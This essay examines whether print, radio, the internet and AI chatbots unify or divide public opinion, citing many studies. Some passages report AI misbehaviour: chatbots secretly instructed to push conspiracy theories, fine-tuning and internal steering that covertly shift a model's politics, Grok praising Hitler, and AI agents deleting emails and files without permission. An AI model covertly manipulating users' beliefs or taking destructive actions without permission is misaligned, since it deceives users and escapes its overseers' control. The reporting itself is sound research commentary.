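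Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is not the same as listening. Rwandans carried radios to the fields and gathered wherever the signal was good. One militia member listened from the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. By Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception, yet 34% of households owned a radio.

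Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. Given two villages not used to fit it, Yanagizawa-Drott's model identified the one with more perpetrators 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. Research by the political scientist Scott Straus points the same way. Most of the 210 perpetrators he interviewed said that local people had recruited them, and he found that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

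The prediction test could easily miss a cause behind a tenth of the violence, because such a cause might add almost nothing to a model that already includes each village's district and population. The point about listening also allows for a larger effect, because if many people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, comparing villages understates what the station did. Danning accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, written for FIRE, the free-speech group that employed him, he explains that he is disputing the belief that radio turned ordinary people into haters. Yanagizawa-Drott's study is poor support for that belief. It fits better with a station that told organized killers, and people under pressure to join them, that the government was on their side.

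### Croats who listened to Serbian radio

Serbia's public radio stations broadcast for Serbs, but their signal reaches eastern Croatia, where Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995. The two peoples speak nearly the same language. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) drove through 139 Croatian villages with a portable radio to find where they could pick up the Serbian stations. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in villages with reception, on a base of about 7%. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" were also much more common there.

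Only 16 of the villages had reception, so a few unusual places could have strongly affected the result. But an analysis using calculated signal strength in 417 villages gave a similar one, and Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect. The team also ran an experiment with 80 Croatian students, who listened to Croatian radio alone or mixed with Serbian programmes. Those who heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, especially if it came from the nationalist public stations, while their views of Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

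The published version of *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (Dellavigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) reports that most Croats who tuned in to Serbian radio were not looking for politics, and many wanted the music. In the earlier version, the radio persuaded only 3 to 4% of listeners to switch to the extreme parties, far fewer than the 28% persuaded by Coughlin's broadcasts. Moderate nationalists lost votes, and in some of the estimates the centre-left gained a little, so the electorate spread out at both ends. In this case, more contact with the other side's media made affective polarization worse.

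### Was it the medium or the people who ran it?

Some people conclude from this history that control of the transmitter mattered more than the medium. Germany supports this best, since the same stations reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933, once the Nazis controlled them. Radio also worked against dictatorship in occupied Italy. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used monthly changes in sunspots, which affect how far radio waves travel, and found that the BBC strengthened armed resistance to the Nazis and Italian fascists.

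Italy also shows the limits of control, because the occupiers ran the country's own stations but could not keep the BBC out. Broadcasters could not decide how listeners would respond, either. Nazi radio made some towns less hostile to Jews, and Serbian radio won votes for Croatian nationalists, presumably against the broadcasters' intentions. Coughlin had money for airtime and a remarkable voice, but no station or government behind him.

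The medium also mattered, because it determined how many outlets a government had to control. Hitler's government gained the use of every German radio station within days of taking office, which no ruler could have done with the scattered presses of Luther's time.

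## Did the internet drive people's beliefs apart?

Unlike radio, the web had no limited set of wavelengths to allocate, and by the mid-1990s anyone with a computer and a telephone line could publish a page without a licence. Many people expected this to unite the world. *Socializing Alone* (2026) describes predictions of a "death of distance" and a "global village", as well as gloomier predictions of echo chambers, in which people hear only views like their own.

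In *Electronic Communities* (1997), Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson tried to work out which prediction would come true, and when. They called the bad outcome cyberbalkanization, after the divided Balkans. Their model represents each person by a list, P, of how much they know about each of several topics. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their lists, (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖), which is 1 if they know the same topics in the same proportions and 0 if they have no topic in common. A second measure, the balkanization index, runs from 0, when everyone belongs to every community, to 1, when no two communities share a member.

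In a hypothetical example, twelve people with three specialities live in small, mixed neighbourhoods. Their average similarity is 0.77 and the index is 0.35. If the internet lets them reach one another and they have unlimited time, all twelve connect and the index falls to 0. But if each can keep up with only a few contacts and they prefer people in their own speciality, they can replace their neighbours with those people online. Average similarity then drops to 0.27 and the index rises to 1.

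This only happens if people want less varied company than they already have. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stressed that the same technology would mix people more if they like variety. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more confident in *Republic.com* (2001) that the internet would drive people apart. He thought that newspapers, broadcasters, workplaces and parks exposed people to opinions they had not gone looking for, and that the internet would let them avoid those opinions.

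### How mixed were online audiences?

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, tested Sunstein's comparison. For each news site, they calculated the share of conservatives among visitors who called themselves conservative or liberal. A person's exposure is the average of that share over the sites she visits. The isolation index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It would be 100 if the two groups never used the same site, and 0 if everyone got all their news from CNN.

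In 2009 the average conservative's exposure online was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, which gives an index of 7.5. The table compares this index with those for other media and for the people Americans knew in person.

| Where people got news or met others | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 1.8 |
| Cable television | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| **Internet news** | **7.5** |
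| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Broadcasters mixed their audiences better than the internet did, as Sunstein argued, but he was wrong about workplaces and neighbourhoods, which were far more politically segregated than both. The segregation figures for personal contacts may be somewhat too high, because respondents had to judge other people's politics and counted only people with strong views.

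Online segregation stayed low partly because most people got their news from a few large, fairly centrist sites. Visitors to extreme sites also read widely. People who went to Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times. Political blogs were more divided. *Jointly They Edit*, a study of Wikipedia editors, describes earlier research showing that liberal and conservative bloggers mostly linked to their own side before the 2004 election. When they linked to opponents, they were usually attacking a caricature of their views. But blogs made up a very small share of what people read.

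Gentzkow and Shapiro's data come from before Facebook and Twitter became major sources of news. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched Twitter accounts to voter files covering 180 million Americans. It finds that users tend to build politically uniform networks, but argues that complaints about online echo chambers overlook the ones people live in offline. Two people can read the same story and draw opposite conclusions, so a mixed audience does not guarantee agreement.

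### Did the internet make parties dislike each other?

Americans grew more polarized as they went online, but that timing is weak evidence that the internet was the cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight survey measures, including how often people vote for one party throughout the ballot, into a single index. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, the index rose 28% in about twenty years. It rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those under 40, although the older group used social media about a third as much.

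That is evidence against the internet being the main cause, but it does not rule out an indirect effect. Young people might have spread polarization to their parents, or social media might have pushed politicians and television channels to extremes that older viewers then saw. Boxell and his colleagues reply that such indirect effects would have to be very large compared with the direct one.

In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) tested directly whether broadband access increased partisan hostility. Broadband spread more easily in American states that limited what towns could charge internet companies for laying cable under public land, so they used these laws as an instrument for access. Hostility between the parties in 2000 did not predict which laws a state had. Using surveys from 2004 and 2008, they estimated that partisan hostility would have been about 2 percentage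 points higher if every state had adopted the laws most favourable to broadband. Because one unusual state could skew a comparison of only 48, they repeated the analysis using hilly terrain, which makes cable expensive to lay, instead of the laws, and got a similar result.

Their explanation does not require anyone's tastes to change. Suppose a woman reads six articles that favour her party and four that favour the other, a gap of two. If broadband doubles her reading, she reads twelve and eight, and the gap grows to four. Browsing records fit this explanation, since people with broadband consumed far more partisan media than people with dial-up. Trussler (2020) also found that as broadband reached a congressional district, fewer voters split their ballots between parties.

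These findings are compatible if broadband increased partisan dislike a little and something else increased it more. Cable news is an obvious candidate because its viewers are mostly older. Research on individual users also suggests a small effect. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that using Twitter was associated with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization.

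### Mobile internet and trust in government

The internet had a clearer effect on trust. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse freely and watch video on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) combined data on 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared regions of the same country that gained coverage at different times.

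In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade. As a result, confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. An analysis that used lightning strikes as an instrument, because they damage equipment and slow construction, confirmed the finding. Confidence in the local police did not change, which makes sense because people can judge their own police without going online.

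Trust in government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, approval of the government rose. After the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. At least part of the lost trust therefore came from people learning something true, and citizens who all learn of the same scandal come to agree on a fact.

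In Europe, the same change helped populists. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, the growth of 3G in an average region lowered the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and his colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed.

### Why the answer depends on the outcome and the country

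*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles, only 24 of which could show cause and effect. People who used digital media more tended to trust institutions less, support populists more and be more polarized. They also tended to take part in politics more and know more about it, though the findings on knowledge were more mixed. Few articles reported no effect, perhaps because researchers often leave such results unpublished.

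Some of these studies seem to conflict but measured different things. Social media and search engines widened the range of news people saw, while the networks people formed on social media were politically uniform. In one experiment, exposure to opposing views on Twitter increased polarization. In another, two months of news from the other side on Facebook reduced people's dislike of that side's supporters. The results probably differ because the Facebook experiment used news outlets rather than people's opinions, and a news report is less likely to insult the reader.

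Trust can fall across a whole population because a corruption scandal can lower everyone's trust. Affective polarization depends on what each side hears about the other, and Americans could already hear plenty about the other side on cable television and talk radio. Factual beliefs are harder to summarize because people get both real news and rumours on the same phone.

Most of the harmful effects in the review came from Europe and the United States, and most of the beneficial ones from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia. The likeliest reason is that these places already differed in their news media and political attitudes. A villager whose only television channel is state-owned learns much more from a smartphone than someone in Denmark does. In northern Europe, news media with high journalistic standards seem to have limited the far right's gains. In Russia, social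 media increased hate crimes only in places where nationalism was already strong, much as Nazi radio did the most damage in towns with a history of anti-Semitism.

### Experiments with the feed

All this research treats the internet as one thing, but people on social media see what a ranking algorithm puts at the top of their feed. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Related studies of like-minded content on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, and many people concluded that algorithms mattered little.

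Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out a gap in that reasoning, since switching an algorithm off will not undo any lasting effects it has had. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off did not change users' political views, just as on Facebook.

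About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of political views. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media, and people began following conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. People who avoid the default feed may be unusual, so the average user might have reacted differently. Affective polarization did not change in either group.

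People's dislike of the other party did change when researchers made their feeds more or less hostile. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democracy. A browser extension then moved those posts up the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and down for others. Northeastern Global News reports that, on a 100-point scale, feelings toward the other party became about 2 points cooler among participants who saw more of these posts and 2 points warmer among those who saw fewer.

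*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users in 2024. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. The study found significant effects on three of ten outcomes chosen in advance: polarization, good experiences on the platform and time spent there. Smaller controlled experiments support the idea that commercial incentives matter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that audiences grew more polarized when a ranking rewarded engagement and adapted to each user.

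The newer experiments make the Meta results look less reassuring. Ranking can shift political opinions without making the parties dislike each other more, and it can change that dislike within days if it changes how much abuse people see. The effects are small, and nobody has yet run such an experiment long enough to find out whether they fade or build up over years.

### Did social media create these opinions or reveal them?

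The philosopher Dan Williams thinks researchers who focus on algorithms are missing the main point. In Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that social media mostly revealed opinions that were already popular. Editors and broadcasters used to keep many of these opinions out of the media, often for good reason. Once it became easier to reach the public, writers and politicians discovered a large audience for views they had thought were marginal. He thinks this discovery helped right-wing populism more than any false story did.

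Williams relies on two pieces of evidence. Research by Joe Uscinski and others suggests that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common now than in the past. Laurenz Guenther has also found that, on issues such as immigration and crime, the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist one. But Williams thinks editors also kept out a great deal of nonsense and bigotry, and he fears that democracy may not survive so much openness.

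The narrow range of opinion on the three American networks supports his view, and so do the gains populists made as 3G spread. But Guriev and colleagues also found that governing parties lost votes when 3G arrived, even if they were populists. If the internet had only revealed hidden support for populism, populist governments should have done better. The internet seems to have also made people unhappier with whoever was in charge.

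The X experiment is a harder problem for Williams. It assigned the algorithm at random, so the two groups should have started with the same hidden opinions, yet their answers diverged. Williams accepts that algorithms make popular content worse, and an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small enough that his explanation of the larger trend could still be right. His argument also explains why a calmer feed might reduce hostility without ending populism.

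### Who judges claims online?

When editors lost control of what the public could read, other arbiters took over part of their work, much faster than in the age of print. Google began ranking pages about seven years after the first public website, and Wikipedia launched three years later.

Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page contained the words a user typed, so a site could cheat by repeating them. Google's founders counted links instead. Their method, PageRank, scores a page p as:

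PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually about 0.85. In effect, each link is a vote, votes from important pages count for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. The score is also the chance that someone who clicks links at random, and occasionally jumps to a random page, is on page p.

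Google now combines links with many other signals and has people rate its results to test proposed changes. This kind of ranking measures reputation, which is often a good guide to accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of results can influence readers' political beliefs. People on all sides use the ranking, but few know how it works, and one company can change it at any time.

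Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors may include only what a reliable published source has already stated, not their own research or their own judgment of what is true. If reliable sources disagree, the article should describe each view in proportion to its support among them. Two editors who disagree about a vaccine therefore argue over what the medical journals have published.

Wikipedia's editors still have to decide which sources are reliable. They debate this in public and keep a list of their conclusions. In 2017 they agreed to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in most cases. An elected committee can ban people who behave badly, but it does not rule on what articles should say. The system works best for readers who trust universities and established newspapers. In October 2025 Elon Musk, who considers Wikipedia biased to the left, launched Grokipedia, a rival written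 by his company's AI.

Fact-checking organizations such as PolitiFact, founded in 2007, choose a public claim, ask the speaker for evidence, consult records and specialists, and publish a verdict with their reasons. From 2016, Facebook paid such organizations to review posts and showed posts they rated false to fewer people.

In experiments summarized in the FREE Network's *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), false claims by populist politicians persuaded many people. A fact-check corrected their beliefs about the facts but did not change how they meant to vote. It made them much less likely to share the claim, even if they saw only a link to the fact-check. People also shared less when asked to click once more before sharing.

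Fact-checkers had more trouble getting people to accept them as judges. In January 2025 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called them too politically biased and announced that the company would drop them in the United States. Meta replaced them with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. Many users now ask chatbots whether claims are true.

Community Notes, which Twitter began testing in 2021, lets volunteers write a short correction under a post and lets other volunteers rate it. Counting votes would hand the decision to whichever side had more volunteers, so the system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

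predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers people's viewpoints from who tends to rate the same notes alike, without using labels for left or right. It chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. A note normally appears to the public only if its helpfulness score reaches about 0.4.

Suppose the overall average rating is 0.3, half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1, and all are equally generous. Raters on the first side all give a note 1, and those on the other side all give it 0. A note viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2 fit these ratings exactly, so the note stays hidden. A thousand more ratings of 1 from the first side would not change that. Another note averages 0.9 on one side and 0.8 on the other. Its viewpoint is close to zero and its helpfulness is 0.55, so it appears.

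A side can block a result by refusing to agree, as it could in the imperial assembly after the Peace of Westphalia. Most proposed notes never appear, and those on the most bitterly disputed subjects are the least likely to. Notes that do appear often come after most people have seen the post.

Opponents can also agree on something false. Catholic and Protestant judges in the 1620s generally believed in witches, and would have rated a note denying that witches exist as unhelpful.

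## Is AI more like the printing press or like broadcasting?

Print, broadcasting and the web differed in how many voices they let in and in the conditions under which they worked. The table compares those conditions and includes AI advisors as they stand four years after ChatGPT's release.

| Medium | Entry cost | Who controlled entry | Who chose the content | Did governments enforce belief? | Time until accepted arbiters |
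|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, 1450–1650 | A workshop, type and paper | Rulers, city councils and guilds, each in its own territory | Printers, mostly by what would sell | Yes, almost everywhere | 80 to 95 years for rabbis and censors, over 200 for scientific journals |
| American radio and television, 1920–1987 | Low until 1927, then high | A federal commission, from 1927 | Station owners, then the networks | No | About 6 years for licensing |
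| German radio, 1933–1945 | Closed to outsiders | The Nazi government | The Nazi government | Yes | None independent of the state |
| Internet and social media, from 1991 | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone at first, later a few platforms | Users, with algorithms ranking their posts | Not in democracies | 7 years for Google's ranking, 10 for Wikipedia |
| AI advisors, from 2022 | Very high to train a leading model, low to adapt one | A handful of companies | Developers, operators and users | Not in democracies | Still open |

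The price of equipment explains less of this record than one might expect. American radio stations were cheap to start in 1922, but the networks later dominated through licensing and shared programme costs. Print carried rival doctrines because no ruler controlled more than a fraction of Europe's presses. A medium tends to widen the range of accounts when no single authority can shut out newcomers, and to narrow it when one can or when a few producers all want the same large audience.

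A narrow range of accounts can still be dangerous. German radio hurt the Nazis before 1933 and helped them afterwards, so who controls the outlets matters more when there are few of them. Rival doctrines did the most harm where governments enforced belief. In Poland and Transylvania, where the law protected several churches, the churches fought each other far less.

If these patterns hold, AI should make people's opinions more alike as long as a few companies supply most people with AI advisors and compete for the same customers. Opinions should diverge once groups can get their own advisors that no single company or government can change.

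### The case that AI unifies opinion

In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Elon Musk claimed on X that she had tried to run people over. When someone asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, its answer contradicted his claim. Matthews found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers about the shooting, and he now classes chatbots as a converging medium, as he did the network newscasts.

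He thinks this is because developers train their models on much the same enormous body of text, so the models are unlikely to disagree about what a video shows. A social media feed picks different posts for each user, while a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until the user gives it context, and he thinks most people give it little. ChatGPT's memory now supplies context automatically, but the Princeton study before the midterms found that it changed political answers only slightly. Sycophancy worries Matthews most. He suspects that it affects a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying damages will push companies to reduce it.

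Dan Williams, who thinks social media mostly revealed opinions that editors had kept out, took up this idea in an essay of 3 March 2026. He calls language models "technocratising" because they give influence back to experts. His main reason, which Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is commercial. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and a model that spread partisan falsehoods would spoil the product and invite lawsuits. As Eric Levitz writes in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law badly wrong, even if its mistakes are entertaining.

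Williams also thinks models are better at explaining expert opinion than experts are. A chatbot can answer a parent's particular worry about a vaccine, and then her next ten questions, without getting irritated. She can change her mind without losing face, because nobody else is watching.

The news site Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and relies mostly on his own experience with the models. He adds that experts are sometimes wrong and that a society with less variety of opinion may find it harder to notice their mistakes. The network newscasts had this problem, treating support for the Freedom Riders as bias until the country's mood changed.

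In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and expected people to accept his word because he was a doctor. This prediction is compatible with AI strengthening expert consensus, since a patient who can consult a chatbot may defer more to what most doctors think and less to her own doctor.

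The essayist at The Argument points out that the internet made information cheap to produce, but only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power to train a leading AI model. These companies also hire from the same pool of a few thousand researchers. The text they train on favours established sources. Wikipedia, The New York Times and the PLOS scientific journals were among the largest sources in one dataset used to train Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. So when a chatbot gets something wrong, it tends to sound like a Wikipedia editor misremembering an article, and rarely like a conspiracy theorist.

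The essayist concedes that billions of people can use the same few models for opposite purposes. The essayist replies that printers also produced very different books while gatekeepers still controlled production, and that the AI companies are the new gatekeepers. But the gatekeepers of print failed to stop Luther because each controlled only its own territory. The AI companies aren't limited in this way, so the comparison with broadcast networks is stronger than the one with print.

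### Burn-Murdoch's test

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test how the main chatbots shape political conversations. Grok nudged people toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them about equally toward the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. They almost never agreed with claims that elections are rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

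Language models, not real people, played the users, some with opinions taken from the survey, James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% comes from research on AI instructed to persuade people, whereas ordinary chatbots have no such instructions.

The formula has a larger problem, because it makes convergence almost certain. Take a made-up scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), with one user at 90 and another at 10. A chatbot answers 55 to the first and 45 to the second. The first user moves to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83, and the second to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 17, so the gap between them falls from 80 to 66. For any two users:

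new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × gap between the two replies

The formula brings the users closer whenever the replies they get are less far apart than their opinions. Even a chatbot that flattered both, answering 85 and 15, would shrink the gap to 78. But a real conservative at 90 who hears a chatbot agree with him may become surer and move to 95, which the formula does not allow. Burn-Murdoch usefully found that the chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' opinions, but how far people follow those answers is still a guess.

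### The case that AI divides opinion

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to argue either for the theory or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

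| Version of GPT-4o | Told to argue against | Told to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |

The standard model was just as willing as the unprotected one to promote conspiracies, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them. This counts against any theory in which training text alone keeps a model close to expert opinion. But an instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harm, and the newer GPT-5.2 refused nearly every request to promote a conspiracy. As with German radio, the direction of the effect depended on who gave the instructions. The study does not show how often people encounter chatbots instructed to promote conspiracies.

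Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. But hostility fell, even in comments that people seem to have written themselves.

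The comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which strengthened agreement within each side, though nobody knows for certain which comments were AI-assisted. The researchers scored slant by how closely a comment's wording matched speeches in Congress. Longer and more formal comments may contain more phrases from those speeches, which could make AI-assisted writing look more partisan than it is. Still, the shift was concentrated among occasional users, who also showed the clearest signs of using AI, so ChatGPT probably caused some of it.

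This pattern fits neither comparison well, since we would expect opinions to have converged if AI were like broadcasting and hostility to have risen if it were like print.

Entry costs may also be falling faster than the comparison with broadcasting suggests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The Argument's essayist notes that a single workstation can now run older models, but thinks changing their politics is hard. In 2025 Musk's company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company withdrew many of the changes, and the next version still scored as left-leaning in one analysis.

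Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that a model's politics are easy to shift. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with sober right-leaning answers that named no party or politician. The model's answers also shifted right on crime, the environment and even holiday plans, while its score on a mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point. Training on left-leaning answers shifted it left, and the effect also appeared in Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google.

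The researchers had much less control over where the model ended up. They used another model to rate how extreme its answers were, from 0 to 1. On questions that invited hard-right answers, the right-leaning economics training raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28, while training the model to like country music raised it to 0.65. The economics model also became more extreme on questions that invited hard-left answers. Grok's collapse in 2025 looks much like this. A party or church can give a model a political lean for very little money, but it will have trouble making the model reliably partisan without also making it embarrassing.

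Better methods may solve that problem. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a single direction in a model's internal calculations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, it identifies which is which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction as the model wrote changed its answers without retraining. Owners could use such a control to make answers more balanced or to serve themselves, and users would have trouble telling which. Roper argues against Williams that people have merely exchanged newspaper owners for AI company owners, who have less interest in holding the powerful to account.

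### How much can a few old cases prove?

Historians study print and network television closely because so much seems to have followed from them. Media that changed little get less attention, so a list of famous cases probably exaggerates the effects of new media. The table also has too few cases to separate the effects of its five conditions. Even if each condition could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and the table covers five. For example, governments enforced belief in the age of print and not in the age of the web. But Europeans in 1550 and Americans in 2010 also differed in literacy, wealth, medicine and nearly everything else, so nobody can tell from these cases how much the enforcement mattered.

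A more awkward problem is that Matthews and Williams are judging chatbots after about three years, and a medium's early effects can differ from its later ones. In 1490 the Church was still one of the printers' best customers, and Dickinson cites historians who found that Church authorities at first welcomed the press as a way to defend orthodoxy. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that print was a converging medium. An observer in 1922, when the United States had 500 independent stations, could have concluded that radio was a diverging one. Both would have been wrong about the next half century.

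Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, try to make such comparisons more exact. They ask which human activity a technology enters, what principle it uses to organize knowledge there, and what machinery puts that principle to work. They then separate structural consequences, which follow from the machinery itself, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. The production of thousands of identical copies was a structural consequence of printing, but the split in the Church was contingent because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect reformers.

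Their first example is finding information. A library catalogue and a search engine both point to a source, so the reader can see who wrote it and when. A language model blends patterns from across its training text into a new answer, and the sources disappear. Qadri and her colleagues consider this loss structural and think citations only partly repair it. A study of user behaviour cited by The Argument supports their view, since people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above their search results.

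The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* is more hopeful. It notes that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace an answer back to individual sources. Ordinary users lack that access, though, and Qadri and her colleagues themselves say that people can dispute where structural consequences end.

In their second example, summarizing what is known, AI is closer to a network newscast than to a printing press. Critics can challenge the author of a signed encyclopedia article, whereas a model's answer reflects whatever was common in its training text, as adjusted by its developers. Eisenstein's scholars could also lay two books side by side and see the contradiction, but chatbot users may not see how much the sources disagreed unless they ask for both sides.

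AI will not necessarily give everyone the same summary. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will make culture more uniform or break it up. Models are most accurate about what is common, which favours uniformity, but developers could also build systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other. Because Farrell and colleagues compare AI with markets and bureaucracies as well as media, they also point to a danger that has little to do with politics, which is that people who rely on similar summaries may all miss the same thing. Before 2008, central banks summed up the economy in a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

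A weak analogy can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology often do so for purposes that do not depend on the two being alike. The history of print suggests what to watch with AI, such as who can shut out newcomers and whether governments start to demand particular answers, but it cannot show how likely AI is to divide people.

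### What no earlier medium could do

A pamphlet could not answer its reader's objections. Luther's pamphlets and the Rwandan radio station RTLM both seem to have depended largely on local people to win others over in person. An AI advisor doesn't need them, because it reaches as many people as a broadcaster and also argues with each one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders seems to come from the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

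These conversations are usually private. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 4.30 million of them from three public collections. Only 3.9% included politics, and most of those users wanted information or help with a text, such as a letter to an official. After news agencies called the 2024 presidential election, Americans did not bring politics to AI much more often, but those who did expressed more opinions and more extreme ones. People had shared these conversations or agreed to their release, so those they kept private may differ.

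Earlier arbiters relied on other people noticing a problem. Fred Cook could demand airtime to answer an attack because the attack had gone out on the radio, and anyone who sees a post on X can propose a note for it. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) gives the example of Google's Bard, now called Gemini, which declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Researchers found this by asking in both languages. A Russian speaker with no reason to try English would probably never have known.

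Some AI systems can also act for their users. A pamphlet might urge a reader to complain to the city council, while an AI system can write the complaint and, if it has access to the user's email, send it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that print and the internet amplified people who already had power, while AI systems exercise power themselves. This overstates what most chatbots do, since they do little until someone asks, but it describes autonomous agents better. Roper cites a British study that found a fivefold rise in misbehaviour by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026, including some that destroyed emails and other files without permission. Part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of people using agents.

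## How different are today's AI advisors from one another?

AI advisors can only divide people if they tell them different things. Most leading companies promise that their advisors will not take sides. OpenAI's model spec has a section headed "Don't have an agenda", and Anthropic publishes scores for how evenly its models treat opposing political views. Other companies promise advisors with a point of view, and researchers have tested some of these alongside the supposedly neutral ones.

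### Advisors built to differ

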